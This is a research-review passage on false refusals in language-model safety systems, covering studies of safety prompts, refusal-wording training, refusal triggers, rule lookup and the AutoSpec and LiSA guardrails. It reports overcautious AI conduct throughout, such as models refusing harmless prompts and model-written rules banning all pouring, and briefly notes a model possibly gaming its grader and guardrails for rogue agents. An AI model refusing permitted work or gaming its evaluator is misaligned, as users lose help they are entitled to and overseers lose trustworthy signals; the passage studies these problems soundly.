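*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) tested a more specific system prompt, which contained ten principles of responsible research. Eight models received 1,080 requests for help with misconduct, such as hiding a flaw in a study, and 270 legitimate requests about the same research situations. The prompt raised refusals of misconduct requests from 58% to 86%, but refusals of legitimate requests only from 2% to 4%.

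These averages imply that $d'$ rose from about 2.3 to 2.8, while the criterion fell from 0.9 to 0.3. If only the criterion had moved, the models would have refused about 12% of the legitimate requests when refusing 86% of the misconduct. A prompt that asked the models to assess each request for misconduct before responding worked about as well. With it, they refused 87% of the misconduct and 6% of the legitimate requests.

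The principles don't seem to have improved the models' ability to recognise misconduct. When asked directly, the models identified 92% of the misconduct requests without the principles, and adding principles to the question didn't improve their answers. They also wrongly called about a quarter of the legitimate requests misconduct, but refused very few of them in practice. The system prompts probably worked by getting the models to apply a distinction they could already make but often didn't apply when asked to do the task. The $d'$ of a model's refusals can therefore improve even if its ability to recognise harm does not.

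Model-written rules are usually more specific than "prioritise safety". A rule that names a particular trick or mistake may help a model notice something it would otherwise miss.

Gupta and Tanwisuth's prompts, in contrast, came from a list of general priorities rather than recorded failures. Their study supports the claim that a safety instruction can increase refusals without improving judgement, which is one step in the argument about over-restriction. It doesn't show that a model studying failures would write such instructions. It also doesn't show that refusals keep rising as rules accumulate, since each test used a single prompt.

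*Membrane* provides a rough check on rules that a model wrote from harmful requests. On HarmBench, rules with only blocking conditions improved the guardrail's judgement, raising $d'$ from about 1.6 to 2.1, and also lowered its criterion from 0.9 to 0. On AgentHarm, they lowered the criterion by 0.5 but hardly changed $d'$. Adding harmless counterparts then raised $d'$ to 2.9 on HarmBench and from 1.5 to 1.9 on AgentHarm. One-sided rules can evidently improve judgement, but two-sided rules improved it considerably more in this system.

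### Training on refusals and training on reasons

Some systems apply rules through training, as IterAlign does when it fine-tunes a model on its revised answers. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, studied how the wording of such answers affects false refusals. They took four models that had not been trained to follow instructions and trained each on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests with safe answers. The answers to the harmful requests came in three versions: only a refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request", only the reasons for refusing, or both.

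They then increased the number of harmful requests in steps to 2,048. The table shows the change, from the smallest set to the largest, in the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that each model answered. Partial or overly cautious answers count as refusals.

| Model | Statement only | Statement and reasons | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 16% | 39% → 35% | 71% → 70% |
| Mistral 7B | 56% → 41% | 49% → 43% | 75% → 68% |
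| Gemma 2 9B | 50% → 40% | 44% → 42% | 68% → 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31% → 20% | 37% → 34% | 65% → 54% |

As the number of examples rose from 256 to 2,048, the statement-only version of Llama answered 32 percentage points fewer of the harmless prompts but became barely safer, since the share of AdvBench's harmful requests it answered only fell from 3% to 1%. Its $d'$ between the two sets fell from about 1.8 to 1.3, so it became worse at telling them apart as well as more likely to refuse.

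Training on reasons gave much better results, but three of the four models still answered fewer harmless prompts as the safety examples increased. The number of ordinary instructions apparently stayed at 1,024, so harmful requests rose from a fifth of the training examples to two thirds. The experiment can't separate the effect of the number of safety examples from that of their share of the training data.

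After training on 256 examples, Llama refused 98% of AdvBench's harmful requests, whether its training answers gave only reasons or also included a statement. Removing the statements raised $d'$ from about 1.8 to 2.6. On MaliciousInstruct, another set of harmful requests, removing them lowered refusals from 98% to 94% and raised $d'$ only to 2.1. This reduced safety somewhat, but the two versions performed about equally well on four other tests with disguised or adversarial requests.

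Kim and Kim argue that training on a fixed refusal statement teaches the model to link refusal to superficial words. Llama refused to explain how to blow up a balloon after training on refusal statements with reasons, but gave instructions after training on reasons alone. To test this explanation, Kim and Kim added a refusal statement to the reasons-only answers wherever the request contained one chosen word, about 51 of the 256 cases. When the word was "shoot", Llama's compliance with harmless requests containing it fell from 88% to 72%, while compliance with requests about drugs stayed at 80%.

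The result was less clear for "money". Compliance with harmless money requests fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but it also fell to 42% when any of the other four words was chosen instead. Refusal statements can therefore cause false refusals well beyond the words they accompany in training.

The form of the answers also had its own effect on compliance. Starting every reasons-only answer with "Thank you for asking!" cut Llama's compliance with harmless XSTest prompts from 71% to 44%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusal. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of the usual ones raised compliance from 39% to 55%.

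Specific reasons worked better than general ones. Llama complied with 80% of harmless prompts when the answers named the requested action, such as counterfeiting money, but only 66% when they referred to "this kind of behavior". This suggests that a system that trains on model-written principles should produce answers that explain the particular harm.

Kim and Kim kept adding examples after the model had almost stopped complying with harmful requests, whereas IterAlign trains only on failures. Their result applies more directly, as a warning, to systems that train on every red-team prompt, whether or not the model still fails on it.

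The wording of safety answers affects how often a model refuses harmless prompts, even when the model isn't trained on those answers. Kim and Kim put five sample exchanges in Llama's prompt, three of them about safety. Llama answered 81% of XSTest's harmless prompts when the safety answers gave only reasons, and 52% when they also contained refusal statements. A rule memory that stores sample refusals might have the same problem. The experiment did not test a memory that stores only rules, which might avoid it.

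### How harmless details come to elicit refusal

Harmful requests usually contain some harmless details. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video involves asking for help, mentioning a video and wanting to promote a product, which are all harmless on their own. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model trained to refuse this request learns to associate both its harmful and harmless details with refusal. The paper calls the harmless ones refusal triggers.

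To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally. GPT-4o then wrote three further versions, each less like the original than the last. The first only changed the wording, the second could drop one detail, and the third could drop several.

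The researchers trained a Llama 3 model from which someone had removed most of the original safety training. The new training raised its refusal rate on the harmless requests from 4% to 71%, even though ordinary instructions had 80% of the training weight and harmful requests only 20%. Refusals fell to 64% for the versions that could drop one detail and 45% for those that could drop several. When the training used only harmful requests, the model refused nearly all versions.

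A similar test on Llama 2 is harder to interpret. Refusals also fell as the requests became less like the originals, but the model showed the same pattern before the new training, when refusals fell from 22% to 3%. Some of the rewritten requests probably sounded less suspicious. That explains very little of the drop for Llama 3, whose refusals before training fell only from 4% to 2%.

Xue and colleagues also compared the model's internal representations of requests, which are the numbers it computes while reading them. The ordinary user requests that the trained Llama 2 refused were closer to the refusal triggers than the ones it answered. This fits their account, but the refused requests may also have been closer to the harmful originals, which share most of their words with the triggers.

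To fix this, they train the model on the harmless versions, each paired with a helpful answer. The table compares 248 such examples with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public training set. Koala is a collection of ordinary user requests, and SORRY-Bench contains harmful ones.

| Result for Llama 3 | Before training | With Alpaca | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
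| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| SORRY-Bench requests answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples greatly reduced false refusals and kept most of the safety gain, but the model still refused more than half of the hard, harmless prompts from OR-Bench. In this table, refusals were at or above the original level on every test of harmless requests, although Xue and colleagues write that their method brings them below it.

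The Alpaca result is also surprisingly poor. In Kim and Kim's experiment, a related Llama model trained on 1,024 Alpaca instructions and 256 refusals still solved 56% of the same kind of mathematics problem, though its prompt included worked examples. Ordinary instructions can evidently give better results than this, so the comparison may exaggerate the advantage of matched examples.

Xue and colleagues provided better evidence by replacing the matched examples with the less similar versions. Refusals of Koala requests rose from 21% to 55% with the versions that could drop one detail and to 60% with those that could drop several. The model answered about 4% of SORRY-Bench requests, down from 8%. Closely matched examples therefore reduced false refusals much more, but made the model slightly less safe.

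This account applies most directly to systems that fine-tune a model on red-team failures. A model that writes rules can read the request about the filing cabinet and identify the theft as the harm. But it can still base a rule on an incidental detail, as in AIR's rule about copying files. Matched harmless requests could help with both kinds of mistake, and a model can generate them from the recorded failures before any user is wrongly refused.

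### Looking up rules when they seem relevant

Much also depends on how a model applies its rules. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 107 safety rules in 21 categories, based on industry standards and academic tests. They gave three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models a tool for looking up the rules and let the models decide when to use it.

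The table shows the results for the model with 8 billion parameters. The first two columns are averages over five tests of harmful requests and five of harmless ones. The other columns apply the formulas above to these averages, and are only rough estimates because a safe answer to a harmful request counts as a success even if it isn't a refusal.

| Version | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused | $d'$ | Criterion |
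|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 68.9% | 5.1% | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Short safety reminder | 84.2% | 12.7% | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Rule lookup, no training | 96.6% | 22.7% | 2.6 | −0.5 |
| Rule lookup, trained on examples | 97.2% | 15.0% | 2.9 | −0.4 |
| Reinforcement learning added | 99.0% | 4.3% | 4.0 | −0.3 |

The short reminder left $d'$ almost unchanged at all three model sizes, as Gupta and Tanwisuth's findings suggest it would. Looking up rules improved $d'$, but false refusals still rose from 5.1% to 22.7%. Wang and colleagues report that when the prompt always included rules or a list of their categories, models often matched harmless requests to categories that didn't apply. Letting the model choose when to look up rules gave a better balance, but the untrained model still applied them badly.

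Training corrected the false refusals. The first stage used about 3,500 examples, of which about 2,500 were harmless requests that sound sensitive. In the second stage, the model earned 1.5 points for a safe answer to a harmful request. For a harmless request, it earned 0.5 points for a safe answer and another point for helping, so a false refusal missed two thirds of the available reward. By contrast, COCOA's reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for following its rules, had increased false refusals.

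One published example is the question "How do I beat my wife in checkers?" A comparison model, trained on reasoning that quoted safety rules, connected the question with harassment and refused. The model trained to look up rules consulted them, decided they didn't apply, and gave strategy advice.

Two-sided rewards seem a more likely cause of the fall in false refusals than less frequent rule lookups. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made the model look up rules more and more often, so they gave extra weight to whichever choice was less common, looking up rules or not. In the smallest model, this reduced lookups by about 10%, but the false refusal rate was 6.0% with the adjustment and 4.4% without it. The adjustment mainly helped with general reasoning, where the average score rose from 76.5% to 79.1%. A small penalty for each lookup on harmless requests worked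 poorly because the model soon stopped looking up rules for those requests altogether, and the false refusal rate was 5.5%.

The size of that improvement is uncertain. The same guardrail model, Qwen3Guard, scored the answers in both training and the final evaluation, so the trained model may have learned to produce what Qwen3Guard in particular scores highly. OR-Bench was also the source of both the harmless training requests and some of the test prompts. Between the two stages of training, refusals of hard OR-Bench prompts fell from 43.8% to 5.2%, while refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts fell only from 12.4% to 5.6%. The original model, without a safety prompt, had refused 3.2% of the XSTest prompts.

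Dong and colleagues trained models on labelled examples of when to act and when not to, and found an even narrower improvement. Accuracy on new questions of the same kind rose by 17 to 24 percentage points, but the gain in discriminability did not carry over to other tests.

The most useful finding for a system with model-written rules is that the same rules can produce many false refusals or few, depending on how the model applying them was trained. But Wang and colleagues never changed the 107 rules and rewarded only the model that consulted them. Their training can teach a model to recognise when a rule doesn't apply, but it leaves overly broad rules unchanged for any other model that uses them.

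## AutoSpec: repairing rules with both missed harms and false alarms

AutoSpec, a system published in June 2026, edits the rules instead of training a model to apply them better. It learns from both missed harms (dangerous actions allowed) and false alarms (harmless actions blocked). It cut false alarms from 31 to 2 for a coding agent whose expert rules blocked too much. For a household robot whose rules were too lax, it cut missed harms from 35 to 3 but added 4 false alarms. The tests were small, and AutoSpec can build rules only from conditions that people wrote in advance.

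### How AutoSpec edits a rule

AutoSpec starts with rules that experts wrote in AgentSpec, a language for agent guardrails (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025). Each rule has an event to watch for, conditions to check and a response, such as stopping the action or asking the user. Each condition is a small program that returns true or false depending on, for example, whether a command is destructive or a robot is near a stove. AutoSpec has 16 to 24 conditions for each kind of agent.

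The feedback comes from traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent did. A person labels each whole trace safe or unsafe, without having to identify the step that caused the trouble. In a deployed system, the labels could come from users who approve or reject actions that the agent asks about. AutoSpec then repeats four steps:

1. It runs the current rules on the labelled traces and collects the false alarms and missed harms.
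2. A logic program looks for conditions that separate the two groups of errors.
3. AutoSpec uses those conditions to build candidate edits.
4. It scores every candidate on all the labelled traces and keeps the best one. If none beats the current rules, it stops.

This method is called counterexample-guided synthesis. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) describes the standard version, in which a learner proposes a program and a checker compares it with a formal specification. If the program fails, the checker can return an example of the failure. AutoSpec has no specification of safe behaviour, so its checker only counts errors on the labelled traces. It can accept rules that get some traces wrong, and it misses any mistake that the traces don't reveal.

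The type of error determines which edits AutoSpec considers:

| Edit | Error that calls for it | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Add a condition | False alarm | The rule applies only if something else is also true |
| Add an exception | False alarm | The rule no longer applies in a named case |
| Add a branch | Missed harm | A second rule covers a new case |
| Drop a condition | Missed harm | The rule applies more widely |

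Broadening a rule can cause new false alarms, so AutoSpec can also combine a narrowing edit with one or more broadening edits. When the researchers allowed only single edits, F1 on the code traces was 0.72 instead of 0.98.

### The file-deletion example

*AutoSpec* illustrates the edits with a rule that blocks every destructive command. The rule causes false alarms when an agent deletes temporary files, so AutoSpec adds an exception for them. The new rule then misses a harmful deletion that used `shutil.rmtree`, a Python function that deletes a folder and everything in it. AutoSpec adds a branch for that function, and the rule becomes

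$$(\text{destructive command} \land \lnot\,\text{temporary file}) \lor \text{uses rmtree}.$$

The exception for temporary files doesn't cover the new branch. The rule allows an agent to clear a temporary folder with an ordinary delete command but blocks it from using `shutil.rmtree` on the same folder. With one-sided feedback, this fault would remain indefinitely. AutoSpec can fix it by adding the same exception to the branch, but only after someone labels a trace in which an agent harmlessly uses `shutil.rmtree`.

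The exception may also be too wide. A single event can be a whole script, which might delete both a temporary file and the user's photographs. If the exception applies to any script that touches a temporary file, it will let this one through. An example like this, labelled as a missed harm, would reveal the problem.

AgentGuard, the system by Dai and Wang, had to work out its exceptions from failures alone. AutoSpec can derive them from recorded false alarms.

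### Finding conditions that separate the errors

AutoSpec finds useful conditions by inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, explain it with four people, of whom only Alice is happy. Alice builds lego for a living and enjoys it. Bob builds lego but doesn't enjoy it, Claire enjoys lego but is an estate agent, and Dave is an estate agent who doesn't enjoy lego. The program infers that lego builders who enjoy lego are happy.

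Bob shows that building lego isn't enough, and Claire shows that enjoying it isn't either. In AutoSpec, missed harms are the positive examples, like Alice, and false alarms are the negative examples, like Bob and Claire.

AutoSpec's solver, ILASP, looks for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples. A rule with fewer conditions applies to more cases, so this preference can favour broad rules unless negative examples exclude them. *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2020) gives an example with three coins, each flipped twice. The first coin landed heads both times, but ILASP produced a rule that any coin could land either way. It made an exception for the first coin only after receiving a negative example that ruled out tails for that coin.

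In AutoSpec, the solver only selects conditions, and the four edits turn them into rules. Suppose a rule blocks every network call it detects. It wrongly blocks two scripts that fetch software package information and misses one that steals credentials by a route the network condition doesn't detect. The solver selects "reads credentials" and "contacts an external host" because both are true of the missed script and neither is true of the false alarms.

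In this example, according to *AutoSpec*, the two conditions hold at different steps of the script's trace, but a rule checks only one event at a time. A rule that required both conditions would therefore miss the theft unless the code for one of them also looked back at earlier steps. The researchers say conditions can include such history, but someone has to write them that way.

### Corrections in both directions

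The main experiment compared AutoSpec with the original expert rules, AutoSpec without logic programming, a random search through possible edits, and a language model that classified traces after seeing five examples of each label. The code test included 38 harmful traces, and the robot test included 52.

| Method | Code: false alarms | Code: missed harms | Code: F1 | Robot: false alarms | Robot: missed harms | Robot: F1 |
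|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 31 | 1 | 0.698 | 0 | 35 | 0.493 |
| Language model | 0 | 12 | 0.813 | 9 | 4 | 0.881 |
| AutoSpec without logic programming | 0 | 26 | 0.480 | 0 | 26 | 0.667 |
| Random search | 32 | 1 | 0.692 | 0 | 35 | 0.493 |
| AutoSpec | 2 | 0 | 0.980 | 4 | 3 | 0.933 |

The expert code rules were far too broad. If the test had the same mix of traces as the whole collection, about 42 were harmless, and the rules blocked roughly three quarters of those. Such rates are not unusual for guardrails based on fixed patterns. In *StepShield* (2026), one such guardrail detected 86% of rogue agent behaviour but also flagged 78% of harmless behaviour. Only 8.1% of the traces were rogue, so 91% of its alerts were false.

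AutoSpec reduced both missed harms and false alarms on the code traces, so its rules were better regardless of how the two errors are weighted. A score that counted only missed harms could not have produced this result, because removing any of the 31 false alarms would not have improved it.

The robot rules, by contrast, were too permissive, and AutoSpec made them more restrictive. The revised rules caught 32 more harmful tasks but blocked 4 of the 48 harmless ones. On this mix of tasks, the change is worthwhile unless a false alarm is more than eight times as bad as a missed harm. Two-sided feedback therefore corrected each set of rules in the direction it needed. However, the researchers never ran AutoSpec with missed harms alone, so the robot experiment doesn't show how many more harmless tasks one-sided feedback would have blocked.

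It is unclear why the expert robot rules performed so badly. They caught only a third of the harms in AutoSpec's test, but when Wang and colleagues tested hand-written AgentSpec rules on SafeAgentBench, the source of AutoSpec's robot tasks, the rules stopped every dangerous task. The two studies may have used different rules or different standards of safety, since AutoSpec's labels also count carelessness, such as approaching a danger zone without precautions. AutoSpec is partly meant to adapt old rules to a new standard, but the 35 missed harms may be weak evidence of how well experts write rules for a standard they know.

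On the code traces, 38 correct detections and 2 false alarms give a precision of 0.950, not the published 0.960, and an F1 of 0.974. The paper describes both tests as held out, meaning that AutoSpec had not used the test traces to refine its rules. But the robot test included all 52 harmful robot traces in the collection, and AutoSpec's F1 scores in both tests are identical to those reported for the traces used to refine its rules.

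### The transfer test

A separate transfer test gives cleaner evidence because the researchers refined the rules on 70% of the traces and tested them on the other 30%. On the held-out code traces, precision was 1.000, recall was 0.917 and F1 was 0.957, down from 0.973 on the traces used for refinement. On the held-out robot traces, precision was 0.800, recall was 0.889 and F1 was 0.842, down from 0.889.

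The paper doesn't give the counts behind these rates. For a code test of about 57 traces, the most likely counts are 2 missed harms out of 24 and no false alarms. For a robot test of 30 traces, the most likely counts are 2 missed harms out of 18 and 4 false alarms out of 12 harmless tasks, which would mean the new robot rules blocked a third of the harmless tasks. Twelve tasks are too few for a good estimate, but the F1 of 0.842 alone doesn't show that false alarms could be this common.

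A random split can also put closely related traces in both the refinement and test sets. The harmful code traces come from *RedCode* (2024), a set of sample programs written by hand for each type of risk and then expanded with the help of AI. AutoSpec uses up to four traces from each of 25 risk categories, so some test traces may closely resemble ones used for refinement.

AutoSpec chooses edits by their score on the same traces it used to propose them. It tried 319 candidates for code and 600 for the robot, so some may have scored well by luck. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guardrail for production systems, uses a stricter procedure. It keeps near-duplicates and variants of the same attack together when dividing the examples, then uses one group to propose changes and another to decide whether to accept them. No change takes effect automatically.

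### Both labels are not enough

A version of AutoSpec without logic programming received both kinds of error and could make the same edits, but it ranked conditions by simple coverage counts. On the code traces, it raised no false alarms but missed 26 of 38 harms, a recall of 0.316. Its F1 was lower than that of the rules it was supposed to improve. Even when it learns from both kinds of error, a system can produce poor rules if it cannot find the conditions that separate harmful traces from harmless ones. The rules here were much too lax, so learning from both kinds of error can fail without causing over-restriction.

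The researchers attribute the poor code result to overfitting, meaning the rules fitted the refinement traces too closely and failed on new ones. However, the rules did no better on the refinement traces, where the reported recall was also 0.316. AutoSpec accepts only edits that improve its score, so this version probably started from something weaker than the expert rules. In another experiment, the code rules started from a single condition that never fired. The version without logic programming stopped after two rounds with an F1 of 0.203, while the full system reached 0.980 in four.

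The comparison is fairer on the robot traces, because both versions started from the expert rules. On the traces used for refinement, F1 rose from 0.493 to 0.758 without logic programming and to 0.933 with it.

### How the harmless code traces were made

The harmful code traces came from an existing benchmark. The researchers generated the harmless ones by prompting GPT-5.1-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, to mirror the harmful categories without triggering the security conditions. AutoSpec builds its rules from such conditions, so this instruction probably made the two groups easier to separate. The hardest harmless cases would be those that do trigger the conditions, such as a maintenance script that has good reason to delete system files. Some difficult cases evidently remained, since the expert rules still blocked 31 harmless traces, but AutoSpec might have much more trouble with ordinary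 programming work.

When harmful and harmless examples come from different sources, a classifier can also learn to recognise the source instead of the harm. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on 18 datasets to recognise malicious prompts and measured their AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts than when Fomin held out whole datasets for testing, because the classifiers had partly learned to recognise the datasets.

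AutoSpec's short list of conditions makes this mistake less likely, but a condition could still separate the groups by differences in how GPT-5.1-Codex and RedCode's creators write code. This problem should affect the robot traces less, because the harmful and harmless ones came from the same benchmark. AutoSpec also did worse on the robot traces than on the code.

The labels may be uncertain too. Wang and colleagues reviewed 333 programs that their rules had flagged in RedCode's risk categories and judged 58 of them harmless. AutoSpec treats every label as correct, although real users will sometimes approve or reject an action by mistake.

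### What F1 counts as an improvement

AutoSpec keeps the candidate with the highest F1 and breaks ties in favour of precision. This choice implies a view about how many false alarms one missed harm is worth. With $P$ harmful traces, $m$ missed harms and $f$ false alarms,

$$F_1 = \frac{2(P-m)}{2P-m+f}.$$

For small changes, one more missed harm lowers F1 as much as about $(2-F_1)/F_1$ more false alarms. That is three false alarms when F1 is 0.5 and about one when F1 is 0.98. As the rules improve, AutoSpec therefore comes close to treating the two errors as equally bad, which would be hard to defend for an agent that could delete a company's database.

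*Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (2024) criticises F1 for treating the two errors equally and proposes a measure that explicitly sets how much worse one is than the other. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) recommends the F-beta score when one error matters more than the other. With $\beta = 2$, one missed harm lowers the score about as much as four false alarms when the score is close to 1. AutoSpec could use either measure without changing how it finds or builds its edits.

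F1 also depends on how common harm is in the test. More than half of the robot traces were harmful, so a rule that blocked every task would have had an F1 of 0.684, well above the 0.493 of the expert rules. AutoSpec's scoring would have favoured blocking everything if it had not found a better candidate, with an F1 of 0.771, in the first round.

If harmful tasks were rare, F1 would have the opposite bias. Suppose each set of robot rules kept its error rates from the main test, but only 4% of tasks were harmful. In 1,000 tasks, AutoSpec's rules would catch about 25 more harmful tasks than the expert rules and block about 80 more harmless ones. The expert rules would then have a slightly higher F1, although many people would accept about three extra false alarms to prevent a harm such as a kitchen fire.

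In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend balanced accuracy, which averages the share of harmful cases caught and the share of harmless cases allowed. This score doesn't depend on the mix of cases, and a rule that blocks everything gets only 0.5. But it also implies a particular trade-off between misses and false alarms. In one of their examples, the first of two classifiers misses 20 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while the second misses 36 and raises 69. Balanced accuracy favours the first, which Collot and colleagues call the correct choice, although F1 favours the second. The first catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, so if the harms are simply added up, it is better only if one missed violation is worse than four false alarms.

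### Conditions and starting rules written by people

AutoSpec can add existing conditions to a rule or remove them, but it cannot write new conditions or change how existing ones work. One AgentSpec rule stops a robot from pouring liquid unless the target is on a list of objects that can safely get wet. If the list included houseplants but not the sink, the robot could not empty a mug into the sink. AutoSpec could not add the sink to the list, so it would need another existing condition that recognised sinks. The errors that remain when AutoSpec stops can show people which conditions are missing.

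People wrote the initial expert rules too, so the experiments do not show whether false alarms can be used to correct rules that a language model wrote. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules, and some were much too broad. o1 turned a vague guideline about pouring liquids safely into a complete ban on pouring, which would stop a robot from watering a plant. Its rule for a self-driving car made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, while the hand-written version also allowed the car to slow smoothly, follow or overtake. The hand-written robot rules seem to have blocked little harmless work, since completion of safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%.

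AutoSpec could repair the pouring ban with a single exception if someone had labelled a harmless case of pouring and written a condition that recognised it. Its success with a code rule that initially never fired suggests that it can repair a poor starting rule. But that rule was too narrow, and the researchers didn't test a very broad one written by a model.

### The practitioner study

Readable rules could help people find faults that the labelled traces don't reveal. The researchers asked ten practitioners, each with more than a year's experience building or deploying machine-learning systems, to compare AutoSpec's rules with the language-model classifier's explanations in four scenarios. On a five-point scale, AutoSpec scored 4.97 for being easy to understand, against 3.45 for the classifier. It scored 4.83 against 2.73 for being easy to modify, and 4.80 against 2.77 for trust. AutoSpec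 was rated higher in 101 of 120 comparisons and tied in the other 19.

The participants saw the correct label for every trace, and they did not rate the original expert rules, which are in the same readable form. The high scores may therefore reflect the advantages of written rules in general. The participants proposed exact changes to AutoSpec's rules, but the study did not measure whether those changes would have reduced errors. A harder test would show people a rule with a hidden fault, such as the missing exception for `shutil.rmtree`, and count how many noticed it.

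## LiSA: corrections in both directions, narrow rules and evidence thresholds

AutoSpec can only combine conditions that people wrote in advance. LiSA, a guardrail that appeared in May 2026, has a language model write new rules in plain English from mistakes that users report, including false refusals. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (*LiSA*, 2026) tested it in simulated deployments on three benchmarks, where the average F1 rose from 0.818 to 0.962. LiSA also beat a simpler rule memory, mainly because it writes narrow rules for cases that look alike but need different decisions. But the published scores don't separate false refusals from failures to refuse, and the simulation reported every mistake, which real users won't do.

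### From a day's mistakes to a rule

LiSA adds a rule memory to an existing guardrail, which allows or refuses each request. In the experiments, the guardrail was a small, fast model, either Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. At the end of each day, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the reported mistakes alongside the correct decisions and writes at most three broad rules. Each rule recommends allowing or refusing.

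Kim and colleagues print two broad rules, and both recommend allowing information to be shared. One lets people in confidential roles share general or public information, such as event schedules, if they disclose nothing protected. Under the other, the guardrail considers only the exact piece of information someone wants to share. For example, a person's volunteer work does not become secret because that person also has a sensitive secret. Both rules correct a guardrail that refuses too much, so a system that received feedback only about wrongly allowed disclosures would have had no basis for writing them.

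Every night, LiSA also rebuilds its memory and merges broad rules that are worded similarly. For each request, it retrieves at most two broad rules and two narrower ones, along with similar past cases. Before deciding, the guardrail model checks whether each rule fits the request, and it can skip any that don't. If LiSA finds no usable rule, the original guardrail decides alone.

### Similar cases that need different decisions

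Kim and colleagues use an example about co-workers to explain why rules need to be narrower. Sharing information with a co-worker is usually fine for routine coordination, but not if the information is a client's insurance details and the co-worker has no clear need to know them. A broad rule that allows sharing between co-workers would let the insurance details leak, and a broad rule against it would stop people from arranging a meeting.

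*Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi, Suciu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which an insurance agent replies to a co-worker's direct message with clients' insurance information. Yi and colleagues labelled this inappropriate, but Gemini 2.5 Pro approved it on the assumption that direct messages between co-workers are a secure way to share business information. If the co-worker were looking after those clients while the agent was on holiday, the same message would probably be fine.

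LiSA finds such boundaries by grouping reported cases with similar descriptions. If a group contains at least one request that the guardrail should have allowed and one that it should have refused, LiSA creates local rules for both decisions. It fills in a fixed template with the details that differ between the two sides. For the co-workers, a hypothetical pair of local rules might be:

- **Allow** sharing between co-workers when the information is a schedule or a task update.
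- **Refuse** sharing between co-workers when the information is a client's insurance details and the recipient has no stated need for them.

One published pair of local rules covers telling someone that a man named Ben attended a public lecture. The rules list two differences between the appropriate and inappropriate cases. The first, which is useful, is that the appropriate cases involve public lectures and interfaith dialogue, while the inappropriate ones involve fringe groups with radical beliefs. The second is that Emily "expressed concern" in one case and Sarah "shared her growing fears" in another, which has no obvious bearing on whether to share the information. Like AIR's rule about copying files, these rules include an incidental detail from the cases they were based on.

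LiSA needs reports of both false refusals and harmful compliance to create local rules. It groups only reported mistakes, so a mixed group must contain at least one of each. If nobody reported false refusals, every correctly labelled case would have the label "refuse", and LiSA would create no local rules.

### How much evidence a broad rule needs

A broad rule can affect many later decisions, so LiSA withholds it until enough evidence supports it. LiSA counts the reports that agree with the rule's recommendation, $s$, and the reports that contradict it, $c$. The rule's true accuracy, $\theta$, is unknown, and LiSA starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Given the counts, the probabilities then follow a Beta distribution:

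$$\theta \mid s,c \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1+s,\ 1+c).$$

LiSA uses the 5% quantile of this distribution, the value that the true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability, as its confidence in the rule. If there are no contradictions, the probability that $\theta$ is below $x$ is $x^{s+1}$, so the confidence is $0.05^{1/(s+1)}$. One supporting case gives $0.05^{1/2} \approx 0.22$, and ten give $0.05^{1/11} \approx 0.76$, although the observed accuracy is 100% for both.

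| Supporting reports | Contradicting reports | Observed accuracy | Confidence | Above 0.55? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.22 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 0.549 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.61 | Yes |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | 83% | 0.48 | No |
| 7 | 1 | 88% | 0.57 | Yes |

The default confidence threshold is 0.55, so a rule needs five supporting reports if nothing contradicts it and seven if there is one contradiction. LiSA also stops using a rule if its confidence later falls below the threshold. For example, if a refusal rule with five supporting reports causes one false refusal and somebody reports it, the confidence falls from 0.61 to 0.48. In Hu and Hooi's memory, by contrast, a false refusal leaves the rule that caused it unchanged.

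Local rules have no evidence threshold. LiSA shows them to the guardrail model with their counts, because they are meant to flag conflicts that a broad rule would hide.

LiSA can set different thresholds for rules that recommend refusing and rules that recommend allowing. As in the earlier calculation, let $w$ be the number of false refusals that one harmful answer is worth. When a refusal rule changes a decision, it prevents harm with probability $\theta$ and causes a false refusal with probability $1-\theta$. The rule is worth using if $w\theta > 1-\theta$. For a rule that recommends allowing, the condition is $\theta > w(1-\theta)$. Rearranging gives the accuracy that each kind of rule needs:

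$$\theta_{\text{refuse}} > \frac{1}{1+w}, \qquad \theta_{\text{allow}} > \frac{w}{1+w}.$$

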